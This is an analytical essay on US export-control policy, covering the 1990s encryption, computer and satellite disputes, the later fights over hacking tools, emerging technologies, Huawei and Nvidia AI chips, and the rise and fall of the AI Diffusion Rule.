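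In May 1999 the Ninth Circuit upheld Bernstein's victory by two votes to one. In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), the majority treated the licence requirement as a prior restraint, a rule that makes people get official permission before they speak. American courts accept such rules only with strict safeguards, and the judges found none of the necessary ones. Officials could refuse a licence on vague national security grounds. They had 90 days to decide, but the limit no longer applied if they referred the application to the president. Applicants could not challenge a refusal in court.

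RSA Data Security and a coalition of Silicon Valley software firms filed briefs in the case, but the ruling gave them only limited help. It covered source code, which programmers read and discuss. The judges expressed no opinion on object code, the machine-readable form in which most companies sold their software. Other plaintiffs had lost. Philip Karn wanted to export on disk some code that had already appeared in a book, and a judge dismissed his case in 1996 because, by statute, courts cannot review what the president puts on the munitions list.

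The appeal court withdrew the Bernstein opinion in September 1999 so that a larger panel could rehear the case. That hearing never took place. The government changed its rules in January 2000, and in April the court sent the case back to the trial judge, who ruled in 2003 that Bernstein no longer had standing to sue. He had won every major ruling until then, but he ended with no binding appeal decision. The new rules still freed most published source code from licensing, which was close to what he had asked for. Diffie and Landau believe the government was glad to avoid a Supreme Court decision that might have struck down controls on source code altogether. The case probably affected the treatment of source code more than that of commercial products.

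### Why the government gave way on encryption

Members of Congress had been introducing bills to loosen the controls since 1996. The most important was the Security and Freedom Through Encryption (SAFE) Act. The 1999 version had 257 co-sponsors in the House, more than the 218 votes needed to pass it. Five committees had approved it by 23 July, but in contradictory forms. The Judiciary, Commerce and International Relations committees voted to relax the export controls, while the Armed Services and Intelligence committees voted to strengthen the president's power over them. The president had also promised a veto, and the bill's supporters were not close to the two-thirds majority needed to override it.

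On 16 September 1999, eight weeks after the last committee votes, the administration announced that it would make the change itself. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) followed on 14 January. Firms could export encryption of any strength to private buyers in every country except seven that the United States accused of supporting terrorism. They could also sell widely available "retail" products to foreign governments. Most products still needed a technical review, but a firm could ship to private buyers 30 days after applying unless the bureau objected. Anyone could put freely available source code on the internet after telling the bureau its location.

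Diffie and Landau conclude that the administration gave in to avoid a statute that would have reduced its control. The terms of the rule support this conclusion. The government kept its technical reviews, some reporting duties and a licence requirement for sales of more specialised products to foreign governments, whose communications were the NSA's main target. The SAFE Act might have removed some of these controls. The bill therefore seems to have influenced the outcome even though the full House never voted on it.

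Other pressures also favored the change. Vice President Gore, who announced it, was running for president and wanted Silicon Valley's support. The armed forces hoped to save money by buying commercial software, which would be secure enough only if companies could afford to put strong encryption in it. Programmers around the world were also sharing source code over the internet, so the government could no longer control encryption by regulating a few American companies. These last two pressures built up over several years, and neither explains the timing as well as the votes in Congress and Gore's campaign do.

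Foreign competition had its clearest effect a few months later. In June 2000 the European Union decided to end encryption controls among its members and ten other countries, including the United States. In its January rule, the administration had promised to act if such a step put American exporters at a disadvantage. On 17 July the administration announced matching terms for the same group of countries. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* of October 2000 put these terms into effect, removing the 30-day wait and the distinction between government and private buyers.

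Civil liberties groups still wanted a statute, because a later president could reverse a regulation. Senator Judd Gregg did call for new controls on encryption after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but neither the Bush administration nor other members of Congress supported him, and he dropped the idea within weeks.

### Computers and the moving threshold

The government controlled computer exports by speed, in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Like TPP today, MTOPS measured what a machine could do in principle, not how well it handled a particular task. A computer above the threshold for its destination needed a licence. Because computers became faster every year, a fixed threshold gradually came to cover common machines as well as rare ones.

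In January 1996 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers. Exports to Tier 1, mainly Western Europe and Japan, needed no licences. Tier 2 covered much of Asia, Africa, Latin America and Central and Eastern Europe. Tier 3 held about 50 countries that worried American officials more, including China, Russia, India and Israel. It had separate limits for civilian and military buyers. Tier 4, which included Iran, Iraq and Libya, could buy almost nothing. The limits for the two middle tiers rose as follows.

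| Announced or introduced | Tier 2 (MTOPS) | Tier 3, civilian buyers | Tier 3, military buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 10,000 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 20,000 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 33,000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 45,000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |

The 1996 limits relied heavily on a Stanford University study that the Commerce and Defense departments had commissioned. It concluded that machines of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already too widespread to control and that machines of 7,000 MTOPS would be too by 1997. GAO's *Information on the Decision to Revise High Performance Computer Controls* (1998) found no empirical evidence behind those figures. The study also did not assess what countries such as China could do with the machines, although the departments had asked for this, and the Defense Department made no threat assessment of its own.

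The new limits cut computer export licences from 395 in the 1995 fiscal year to 42 in 1997. But exporters now had to judge for themselves whether a buyer in China or Russia was civilian or military, sometimes without information that only the government had. Seventeen American computers went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. In July 1998 an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to 17 violations of the export laws and received the maximum fine of $8.5 million.

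Congress had already responded to such sales in the defence act for 1998, passed in November 1997. It imposed four main requirements:

- Exporters had to notify the Commerce Department before sending any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country. The Commerce, Defense, State and Energy departments then had ten days to object, and one objection was enough to require a licence.
- Officials had to check such computers after delivery.
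- Before raising the limits, the president had to send Congress a report on foreign supply, on all the important military uses of the newly freed machines, and on the effect of those uses on national security.
- A higher threshold for the notices could take effect only 180 days after that report.

The Act slowed the government down but did not require Congress to approve a change. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) points out that the president's first report, in July 1999, discussed the importance of a healthy computer industry but not how foreign military use would affect American security. Most of the new limits still took effect at once. GAO criticised the two reports of 2000 on similar grounds, and the higher limits again went ahead.

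### Were the computer makers right?

The claim that foreign rivals would take the sales was weak. In 1998 GAO found that American companies and their subsidiaries dominated the overseas market for fast computers. Three Japanese companies competed with them worldwide, but two reported no sales to Tier 3 countries. Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom had export controls similar to America's. Russia, China and India built their own fast computers, but officials believed these had limited capabilities.

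The industry had a much better argument about ordinary parts. In 1999 Motorola and AMD introduced single chips that exceeded 2,000 MTOPS, the level at which Congress had required notice. Customers could buy several such chips and install them in one machine. GAO accepted that the wide sale of processors and components supported the administration's case. The July 1999 report to Congress acknowledged that computers at every level had military uses, from aircraft design to submarine detection, but argued that machines in the newly decontrolled range were too common to control.

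Buyers could also link many small computers into a cluster. GAO's *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000) reports that people had used readily available parts to build clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the new Tier 3 limit. Experts in government and industry told GAO that MTOPS was an outdated measure. But scientists at Los Alamos, a nuclear weapons laboratory, cautioned that clusters were harder to run than to build, and the Defense Department concluded in 2001 that a cluster did not match a single powerful machine. Controls on large computers may therefore have remained somewhat useful for longer than the industry suggested.

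The industry supplied much of the evidence on which officials relied. Company representatives sat on the advisory committee that told the Commerce Department about clusters in May 1999. The industry's influence is easiest to see in the increase of January 2002. The Tier 3 limit had already risen in January 2001, but that August the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports wrote to the new administration to ask for another increase, and President Bush raised the limit to 190,000 MTOPS. Industry representatives had told defence officials that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors would flood the market early in 2002. The Commerce Department did no formal study of foreign supply because, its officials said, the industry had already made its case informally. GAO contacted the ten companies that the president's report had named as makers of such servers, and its *Export Controls*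 (2002) reports that only one was producing them.

### Satellites and the accusations against Loral and Hughes

Satellite makers began the decade with more success than the software industry. In 1996 President Clinton moved control of the last commercial communications satellites from the State Department to the Commerce Department, as he did with encryption. American companies could also launch satellites on cheap Chinese rockets if the president waived sanctions Congress had imposed after the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989. These launches were sensitive because space rockets and long-range missiles use much of the same technology.

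On 15 February 1996 a Chinese Long March rocket crashed just after take-off with a satellite built by Space Systems/Loral. Insurers wanted an independent inquiry before they would cover more launches. Loral organised a review committee that included engineers from its rival Hughes, and the committee's findings on the rocket's guidance system reached the Chinese without a State Department licence. Hughes had also discussed a January 1995 launch failure with Chinese engineers. Both companies denied that they had helped China's missile programme.

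The matter became a political scandal in April 1998, when the *New York Times* reported on a criminal investigation of the two companies. President Clinton had approved another Loral launch in February while the investigation was under way, and Loral's chairman was one of the Democratic Party's largest donors. The House set up a select committee under Christopher Cox, a California Republican. The committee concluded that both companies had passed on information without the necessary licences and had made Chinese rockets more reliable. To settle civil charges with the State Department, Loral agreed in 2002 to pay $20 million, and Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, agreed in 2003 to pay $32 million.

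Congress acted before the Cox committee had finished. Section 1513 of the defence act for 1999, which Clinton signed in October 1998, moved all commercial satellites and related items to the munitions list, effective 15 March 1999. The president could normally take a product off that list, but he could not remove satellites without a new law, because Congress had put them there by statute.

The Act's restrictions applied far beyond China. A satellite maker now needed State Department approval to share technical details with customers and insurers in allied countries, and foreign companies needed approval to transfer satellites containing American parts. European makers saw an opportunity, and in the mid-2000s the French company Alcatel and its successor Thales Alenia Space began selling satellites advertised as free of parts covered by the American munitions rules. Chinese rockets launched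 several of them.

American makers did lose market share. Figures the industry circulated in the 2000s showed their share of world satellite manufacturing falling from well over half before the Act to between about two-fifths and a half afterwards, depending on whether the count used revenue or orders. How much of this decline the Act caused is much less certain. The telecommunications boom ended at about the same time, leaving more companies to compete for fewer orders, and European makers had merged into stronger firms with government support. Customers worldwide also order only a few dozen large commercial satellites in a good year, so a handful of contracts can change the shares noticeably. Surveys in which American companies reported sales lost to the rules are not conclusive, because those companies wanted the rules changed. The satellites sold as free of American parts were a small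 part of the market, but they are stronger evidence, since makers would be unlikely to advertise that feature unless some customers wanted to avoid the rules.

The companies could not get relief from the executive branch alone. In 2009 the House passed a provision to restore the president's authority over satellites, but the Senate did not. Congress also asked the Defense and State departments to assess the risks, and their April 2012 report concluded that most communications satellites could return to Commerce Department control without harming national security. The defence act for 2013, signed on 2 January of that year, let the president move them there but still barred exports to China, North Korea and countries the United States listed as sponsors of terrorism. The new rules came out in May 2014, and most took effect that November.

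### How much did the law matter?

The disputes over computers and satellites began similarly but ended differently. In each, the government relaxed a control in 1996, American companies were then accused of helping a foreign weapons programme, and Congress responded within about two years. For computers, Congress required notices and reports, and the president raised the limits 20 months later and twice more within the following 13 months. For satellites, Congress wrote the control into statute, and companies waited more than 14 years for the president to regain the authority to change it.

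The law cannot explain the whole difference. Congress probably chose the stricter form for satellites because it was angrier about them, and that anger would have made any relaxation difficult for some years. Computers also improved so quickly that a fixed limit would soon have covered ordinary office machines, while no similar change made satellites impossible to control. The Obama administration's wider reform of export controls was slow even where no statute blocked it. Its first rules moving aircraft parts off the munitions list took effect only in October 2013, a year before most of the satellite rules. The statute may therefore have added little delay at the end. Its main effect came earlier, when satellite makers had to persuade both chambers of Congress and not just a president.

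The form of a control also determined which arguments counted. Foreign competition was legally irrelevant to controls on products on the munitions list, and Clinton's 1996 order made it irrelevant to controls on encryption as well, so software makers had to use it as a political argument, in Congress and in public. Computer makers could raise it directly with the officials drafting a report on foreign supply, who did not always check their claims.

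## Does opposition work better before or after a rule takes effect?

In the 1990s firms mostly fought controls already in force. In two later disputes, over hacking tools in 2015 and emerging technologies in 2018, they could object before BIS issued a rule. They won more in those disputes than in the ones over Huawei in 2019 and AI chips in 2022, where the controls came first. Timing is probably not the main reason, because BIS tends to ask for comments in advance when it is unsure about a control, and firms have also failed to stop a control they opposed early.

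| Dispute | First public chance to object | What firms obtained | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking tools | Proposed rule, May 2015 | Almost seven years without a control | A much narrower rule in 2022 |
| Emerging technologies | Request for ideas, November 2018 | No general control on AI | AI chip controls in 2022, without a proposal |
| Huawei | After the listing took effect, May 2019 | About 15 months of sales from foreign factories, then some licences | Wider controls in May and August 2020 |
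| AI chips | After BIS released the rule, October 2022 | About a year of sales of redesigned chips | New thresholds in October 2023 |

### The proposal on hacking tools

In December 2013 the United States and the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 41 countries that keeps a common list of goods to control, agreed to restrict tools for breaking into computers. *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* (Hinck, 2018) traces the idea to the Arab Spring, which revealed that repressive governments were using Western software to spy on dissidents. Kevin Wolf, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department, told Congress that the members had in mind companies such as Italy's Hacking Team, Germany's Gamma and France's Vupen (*Statement of Kevin J. Wolf*, 2016).

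The agreement defined "intrusion software" as code that secretly enters a device and then takes data from it or changes how its programs run. It restricted the products that create, deliver and operate such code, and the technology for developing it. It exempted the code itself because otherwise anyone with an infected computer could have become an illegal exporter by forwarding an email.

The restriction on technology caused most of the problems. Before a manufacturer can judge the risk of a flaw in its program and write a fix, the researcher who found the flaw often has to explain exactly how an attacker could exploit it. That explanation could count as technology for developing intrusion software. Companies that test their clients' defences also use the same methods as criminals, but with the client's consent.

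The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) proposed requiring a licence for every destination but Canada, with almost no exceptions. EFF (2015), a digital rights group, objected that this went further than the agreement required and further than Britain had gone. On the day comments closed, Martin and Willis (2015), writing for Google, estimated that the company would need thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of licences. Its engineers worked in many countries, so the rule could cover their emails, bug reports and even some conversations. Google also argued that the bureau could not solve the problem alone, because the Wassenaar text was too broad.

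BIS received more than 260 comments by the deadline, according to Wolf, almost all of them negative. The security companies Symantec and FireEye objected, as did independent researchers. Two House subcommittees held a joint hearing in January 2016, for which the House Oversight Committee lists witnesses from Symantec, VMware and Microsoft. Wolf told the members that whatever BIS did next, it would not put the proposed rule into effect.

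The government then took up the request to change the international text. Langevin (2016), in *Renegotiation of Wassenaar Arrangement Intrusion Software Controls*, a speech by a Democratic congressman, credits industry, several agencies and 124 other members of the House. A letter from the Commerce Secretary promised to seek deletion of the controls on intrusion software, as Learn Export Compliance recounts. The other Wassenaar members refused to narrow them in December 2016. A year later they accepted three limited changes:

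- The control on products now covered those designed for "command and control" of intrusion software, instead of anything designed to operate or communicate with it.
- The control on technology no longer applied to people reporting a flaw or responding to an attack.
- Software that only provides authorised updates was exempt.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the revised text into American rules with *Information Security Controls* (2021), which also created a licence exception that lets firms send the tools to most countries without applying. Firms now needed licences mainly to sell to government buyers in countries of concern and to most private buyers in places such as China and Russia. For the product categories that already existed, BIS estimated from 2020 trade data that 120 of 980 shipments, about 5% of the total value, would need a licence.

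This interim final rule drew only twelve comments. Some asked for more time to prepare, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved the effective date from 19 January to 7 March 2022 (*Information Security Controls*, 2022). The final version in May was slightly stricter. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2022), it closed a possible loophole and reduced some of the allowances for government buyers. The comments of 2015 therefore achieved far more than those of 2021, but by 2021 BIS had already met the main objections. The remaining complaints were smaller. For example, DLA Piper's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021) warned that the licence exception was complicated enough to discourage some legitimate security work.

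Firms had unusual advantages in this dispute. BIS had begun to doubt the control while drafting it, which Wolf explains is why it took the "unprecedented step" of proposing a Wassenaar control. Other agencies worried about the government's own network defences. The firms could therefore argue that the rule would weaken American security, whereas exporters usually have to ask officials to weigh lost sales against security. Early comments gave BIS evidence for a concern it already had.

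### A request for ideas about emerging technologies

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 required the government to identify and control "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security. Unlike most BIS rules, these controls had to go through a notice and comment period.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2018) listed 14 broad categories, from biotechnology to hypersonic flight. The AI category included computer vision, speech recognition, machine translation and "AI chipsets". The bureau asked how to define an emerging technology, how to choose the ones that mattered, and how controls would affect American leadership, but it did not propose controls on any of the listed technologies.

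In *Unfinished Business*, a study for a commission that advises Congress on China, Rafaelof (2021) counts 246 responses from companies, academics and others. The US-China Business Council, which represents more than 200 American companies, welcomed the promise to avoid harming American leadership in science and industry. A control on a field as broad as machine translation would have affected universities and small software firms as well as large exporters, so BIS could expect opposition from many kinds of organizations.

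By June 2021 BIS had still not published a list. In January 2020 it placed a temporary control on one narrow kind of AI software, which trains neural networks to analyse satellite and aerial images, but it never confirmed that this control came from the 2018 process. In June 2020 it controlled 24 items related to chemical and biological weapons and called them emerging technologies, but these controls came from international talks already under way. A separate notice on foundational technologies in August 2020 drew 54 comments. The Republican chairman's report for the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2024) found that BIS had still not controlled any foundational technology.

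It is unclear how much of this delay resulted from opposition. The committee blamed the culture of BIS and quoted a former head of the bureau who thought its staff saw themselves as promoters of exports. Rafaelof puts more weight on the lack of a definition or a method for choosing technologies. Both explanations are plausible, and neither depends on the comments. Firms also had no draft control to defeat. At most, their comments showed officials how hard it would be to restrict AI as a field without restricting ordinary research and software.

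The respite ended first for AI chips, on which BIS imposed controls in October 2022 under its general powers. This time, firms that had commented on "AI chipsets" four years earlier got no proposal to comment on.

### Huawei: a control with immediate effect

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave Huawei's suppliers no warning. Its *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) added the Chinese telecommunications company and 68 of its foreign affiliates effective 16 May 2019, five days before the rule appeared in the Federal Register. The usual Entity List terms applied, and only goods already in transit could proceed without a licence. National Law Review (2019) reported that the rule would apply from 4:15 p.m. that day, when the notice went on public display, and suggested that BIS wanted to prevent a rush of orders.

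Four days later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) softened the listing with a temporary general licence, which allows certain transactions without individual applications. The *Temporary General License* (2019) covered Huawei and all the listed affiliates. It allowed suppliers to maintain existing networks, support phones already on sale, share information about security flaws and help set 5G standards. It did not let American firms supply parts for new Huawei products. Its main beneficiaries were phone users and network operators, including small rural American carriers that had bought Huawei equipment. The first licence ran until 19 August 2019 (JD Supra), and BIS extended it five times before letting it expire in August 2020. The first extension also covered newly listed affiliates and required exporters to obtain a written certification from Huawei before using the licence (Visual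 Compliance, 2019).

Chipmakers found a more valuable opening in the definition of goods subject to the EAR. The listing applied to a foreign-made product only if it contained more than a minimum share of controlled American content or fell under the foreign direct product rule (White & Case, 2019). For China, the minimum share was 25% of the product's value. An American company that made a $20 memory chip in Idaho would have needed a licence to sell it to Huawei. If the company made the same chip in Singapore with $3 of controlled American content, or 15% of the value, it could sell the chip without a licence, provided the chip also fell outside the foreign direct product rule.

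In June 2019 the memory maker Micron told investors that its lawyers had found that the restrictions did not cover some of its products, and that it had resumed shipping those products to Huawei. Huawei had provided about 13% of Micron's revenue in the first half of that financial year. Intel also resumed some sales. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the chipmakers' main trade group, said publicly that some sales were lawful and that it had discussed the matter with the government. The firms could make these sales without any change to the rule, as long as BIS did not tighten it.

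Huawei's American suppliers also lobbied for licences to sell to it. Getting Huawei off the Entity List would have been much harder, because the responsible committee can add a company by majority vote but must agree unanimously to remove one. Executives from Intel and Xilinx met Commerce officials in late May. A month later, after meeting President Xi in Osaka, President Trump said that American companies could sell to Huawei where national security was not at risk. By late August the Commerce Department had received more than 130 applications and granted none. It approved the first group that November.

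Firms also won an early victory in private. The Commerce Department had drafted a rule lowering the content limit for Huawei from 25% to 10%, but it withdrew the draft in January 2020 after the Defense Department objected. Although the Defense Department's main concern was security, its officials worried, as the industry did, that chipmakers would lose revenue that paid for research.

The relief did not last. In May 2020 BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to chips that Huawei designed and that foreign factories made with American equipment. Huawei could still buy standard chips from other designers, so in August BIS extended the rule to almost any chip made with American technology if Huawei was involved in the transaction. The Semiconductor Industry Association said it was surprised because the administration had previously supported a narrower approach. Micron stopped its shipments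 to Huawei in September, about 15 months after resuming them.

Licences then became important again. Qualcomm, which designs chips for phones, told officials that the restrictions on Huawei could hand foreign rivals a market worth up to $8 billion a year. In November 2020 it received permission to sell Huawei chips for 4G phones, but not for the newer 5G ones. Records that Congress released in 2021 show that the government approved 113 licences for Huawei's suppliers, worth $61 billion, between November 2020 and April 2021. The $61 billion was the most the suppliers could sell under those licences, and actual shipments were lower. Huawei's revenue still fell by 29% in 2021, so the licences weakened the control but did not eliminate its effect.

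Licensing suits firms because they can argue about one product at a time, in private, with officials who know their business. When departments disagree about an application, BIS has the strongest position because its official chairs the committee that hears the dispute and normally decides it, although another department can appeal. The House Foreign Affairs Committee found that in the 2017 fiscal year the chair decided 112 applications without agreement among the departments, approved 66 of them, and went against the majority in 18. But BIS can easily revoke a licence, as it did in May 2024 with some that had allowed Intel and Qualcomm to supply Huawei.

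### Nvidia's redesigned chips

For AI chips, the government acted before it published any rule. On 26 August 2022 it told Nvidia by letter that the company now needed a licence to sell its A100 and H100 chips to China. BIS can impose a requirement on a single company this way. Nvidia warned investors that it might lose $400 million of sales that quarter. BIS published the rule on 7 October.

That rule restricted a chip only if it reached two thresholds, one for computing power (equivalent to a TPP of 4,800) and one for the speed at which it exchanged data with other chips (600 gigabytes per second). A chip that reached only one threshold needed no licence under this entry. Nvidia therefore kept its chips' computing power the same and reduced their connection speed.

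| Chip | TPP | Connection speed (GB per second) | Licence for China under the 2022 rule? | Under the 2023 rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | No | Yes |

Nvidia announced the A800 a month after the rule came out, and the H800 followed in March 2023. The H800 had more than three times the rule's threshold for computing power, but it was still legal to export because its connections were slow enough.

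Connection speed matters because developers train a large model by dividing the work among many chips, which must constantly exchange results. Slow connections leave some chips idle, but engineers can partly make up for this. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. According to its technical report, the company set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage communication. The restriction made training less efficient but did not keep DeepSeek from producing a competitive model.

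By the summer of 2023 the press was reporting that the Commerce Department planned to close the gap. On 17 July the Semiconductor Industry Association publicly asked the administration to hold off on new restrictions until it had consulted industry and outside experts more widely. It called the existing controls too broad, unclear and sometimes unilateral, and warned that more of them would weaken American companies and provoke China. On the same day the chief executives of Intel, Qualcomm and Nvidia were in Washington for meetings with senior officials, including the Secretaries of State and Commerce, the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, and the White House economic adviser, Lael Brainard.

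The administration went ahead three months later. On 17 October 2023 BIS dropped the connection-speed threshold and adopted its present tests of TPP and performance density. The A800 and H800 now needed a licence. The new controls were due to take effect after 30 days, but within a week the government told Nvidia that they applied to its main data-centre chips immediately.

The industry got some allowances. Companies could sell certain less powerful chips, and some powerful ones meant for consumers, if they gave BIS 25 days' notice and it did not object. The technical advisers who had discussed the thresholds with BIS may have helped secure these allowances. The chief executives' visits had no visible effect on the central decision.

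Redesigning chips to stay under the controls' thresholds was still lucrative. Nvidia told investors in November 2023 that China and other affected markets had recently provided 20 to 25% of its data-centre revenue, from products that now needed licences. Its data-centre revenue for the previous nine months was about $29 billion, which implies affected sales of roughly $6 billion to $7 billion. In December 2023 the Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, warned that if a company redesigned a chip around a threshold and it was still useful for AI, she would control it the next day. But the government did not block Nvidia's redesigned H20 until 2025, although BIS kept tightening the controls, including with a December 2024 rule on memory and chipmaking equipment.

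### How much did timing matter?

Four disputes can show how opposition succeeds at each stage, but not how often. If timing made no difference and two of the four disputes ended well for firms, those two would both be the early ones one time in six by chance. Dividing the disputes into early and late also takes some judgement. Firms opposed the October 2023 tightening before BIS issued it, and they lost. In January 2020 they avoided a tighter limit for Huawei before most people knew a draft existed, but seven months later BIS imposed something stricter.

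The larger difficulty in comparing proposed rules with those that take effect at once is that BIS usually chooses which rules to propose. It proposed the rule on hacking tools because it did not know what the effects would be and feared harming the country's own defences. It listed Huawei without warning because it had already decided what it wanted and advance notice would have encouraged stockpiling. Proposed rules are therefore more likely to be ones that officials are willing to change, and they would probably end up weaker than immediate rules even if comments had no influence. If BIS had asked for comments on the Huawei listing, it would probably have received hundreds of objections and listed the company anyway, after Huawei had stockpiled supplies, though a comparison of outcomes alone might suggest that comments could have prevented the listing.

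AI chips are the closest case to a comparison of the same technology at both stages. BIS asked for views on them in 2018 and controlled them without asking in 2022. But official policy had changed by then. The administration wanted to hold back China's most advanced computing, and it had seen Huawei's suppliers use the gaps in a narrower control.

The firms also had different goals. The security companies wanted different rules because the proposed one would have disrupted their daily work for as long as it was in force. Micron and Nvidia could gain a great deal from a year of sales even if they expected BIS to stop them later. Late opposition looks weak when judged by whether the control survived, but much stronger when the revenue earned in the meantime is counted.

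A better test would use controls for which BIS was required to seek comments first. The 2018 Act requires a comment period for controls on emerging technologies. The notice issued that year wouldn't work as a test, because it named whole fields of research and contained no specific control for firms to defeat. Researchers would need to compare each control that BIS later proposed under that part of the Act with the final rule.

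## Why did the AI Diffusion Rule fall, and what replaced it?

The AI Diffusion Rule was meant to set how much advanced computing power each country could buy from American suppliers. The Biden administration announced it on 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office, and published it two days later. Exporters had until 15 May to comply with most of it. On 13 May the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule, and in November 2026 it repealed most of the text and imposed a different worldwide control. Most of the technology firms that spoke publicly about the rule wanted it changed or withdrawn. The new administration probably had a stronger reason of its own to drop it, since fixed limits for each country would have obstructed the chip deals it wanted to negotiate.

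### How the rule divided the world

Exporters already needed licences to send top AI chips to about 40 countries, including China, Russia and much of the Middle East. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) extended the requirement to the whole world, with exceptions. Lawyers soon described this as a three-tier system.

Tier 1 was the United States and 18 allies and partners: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. Companies based there could buy chips without a licence after certifying that they would follow the rules. Tier 3 was Macau and the 22 countries under a US arms embargo, for which BIS kept its presumption of denial. Every other country was in Tier 2, as Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion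 Framework* explains, including India, Israel, Singapore, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). The tiers split the European Union, with ten members in Tier 1 and 17, including Poland, in Tier 2.

Chips could reach a Tier 2 country in four ways. The chip counts below are for Nvidia's H100, which has a TPP of about 15,800.

- **Small orders.** A buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 chips, without a licence. The seller had to send BIS a certification from the buyer, as BIS's *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* (2025) sets out.
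- **Ordinary licences.** Each country had an allocation of 790 million TPP, about 50,000 chips, for 2025 to 2027. BIS would presume approval until the country had used its allocation and then refuse further applications, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* (2025). A government could double its allocation by giving Washington certain assurances.
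- **National authorisation.** A data-centre operator that met American security standards could build up to about 320,000 chips' worth of capacity in a country by the end of 2027.
- **Universal authorisation.** Operators with headquarters in Tier 1 could get one approval for most of the world. They could put no more than 25% of their AI computing power outside Tier 1 and no more than 7% in any single Tier 2 country. American operators also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States.

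Authorised operators had heavy obligations. Their security plans had to cover buildings, networks and staff, and BIS also wanted evidence that they would respect human rights, according to CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*. They had to report nearly every ownership stake held by an entity from China or another embargoed country, down to 1% or $1 million, whichever was lower.

The rule also controlled model weights, the numbers that an AI model learns in training. Anyone who obtains a copy can run the model without its developer's permission. Exporting the weights of a model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations required a licence, unless the developer had published them. Companies in Tier 1 could use an exception, while applications for most other destinations faced a presumption of denial. The control also covered weights produced abroad on American chips, so a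 data centre in Malaysia could not train such a model for a Chinese customer and hand over the weights without a licence.

The small-order allowance let universities and ordinary companies buy the chips they needed, while the larger limits applied to clusters that could train the most advanced models of early 2025. An H100 performs just under 10^15 operations a second at 16 bits, and a well-run training job might achieve 40% of that. At this rate, 50,000 chips, a whole country's allocation, would reach 10^26 operations in roughly two months, while the 1,700 chips of a small order would take almost five years.

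### Why did officials issue it so late?

Officials defended the rule on security and commercial grounds. BIS wrote that advanced models could help people without specialist training make chemical or biological weapons, and could aid cyberattacks and mass surveillance. Officials also wanted to stop Chinese companies from getting around the controls by buying or renting chips in third countries. On the commercial side, they presented the rule as a way to give trusted buyers predictable access. BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) announced new exceptions and authorisations alongside the controls. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said that the United States led the world in AI and chip design and had to keep that lead.

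Officials defended the timing by telling reporters that American models were perhaps six to 18 months ahead of Chinese ones, so any delay would be damaging. Yet the rule gave exporters four months to comply, which was odd if every month mattered. Still, the rule was less improvised than its late date suggests. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) describes it as the product of a broad process across several departments.

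BIS said the delay would give companies time to understand the rule and comment on it. Raimondo said she fully expected the next administration to make changes in response. The outgoing officials were probably trying to make a late rule easier for their successors to accept. But the delay also made the rule easier to abandon, because the new administration could drop it before anyone had to comply.

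By the summer of 2025, BIS had still not filled in the regulations' list of countries that had earned a larger allocation, as CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025) shows. Officials had done some of the practical work, such as giving exporters codes for reporting shipments to authorised data centres in the government notice *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76*. But no established group of foreign governments or companies stood to lose anything if the rule disappeared.

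### What did the firms want?

Oracle, the software and cloud company, attacked the rule before its release. In a blog post on 5 January 2025, its executive vice president Ken Glueck predicted that the rule would be one of the most destructive ever to hit the American technology industry. Three months earlier, Oracle had announced plans to invest more than $6.5 billion in Malaysia, where the rule would let it place no more than 7% of its AI computing power.

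Two trade associations followed within days. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) objected on 6 January to making such a large change during a presidential transition without consulting industry. On 7 January the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), whose members include Amazon and Microsoft, asked Raimondo not to issue the rule. It argued that arbitrary limits on overseas sales would hand the global market to competitors. BIS released the rule despite both objections.

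On the day of the announcement, Ned Finkle, Nvidia's vice president of government affairs, complained that the administration had drafted more than 200 pages in secret and was trying to "rig market outcomes". He praised the first Trump administration's approach to AI and looked forward to a return to it, so the statement was at least partly an appeal to the incoming president. His complaint about secrecy was fair, but his claim that the rule "would do nothing to enhance U.S. security" was much weaker, because limits on large shipments to third countries would have made it harder for Chinese companies to obtain chips there.

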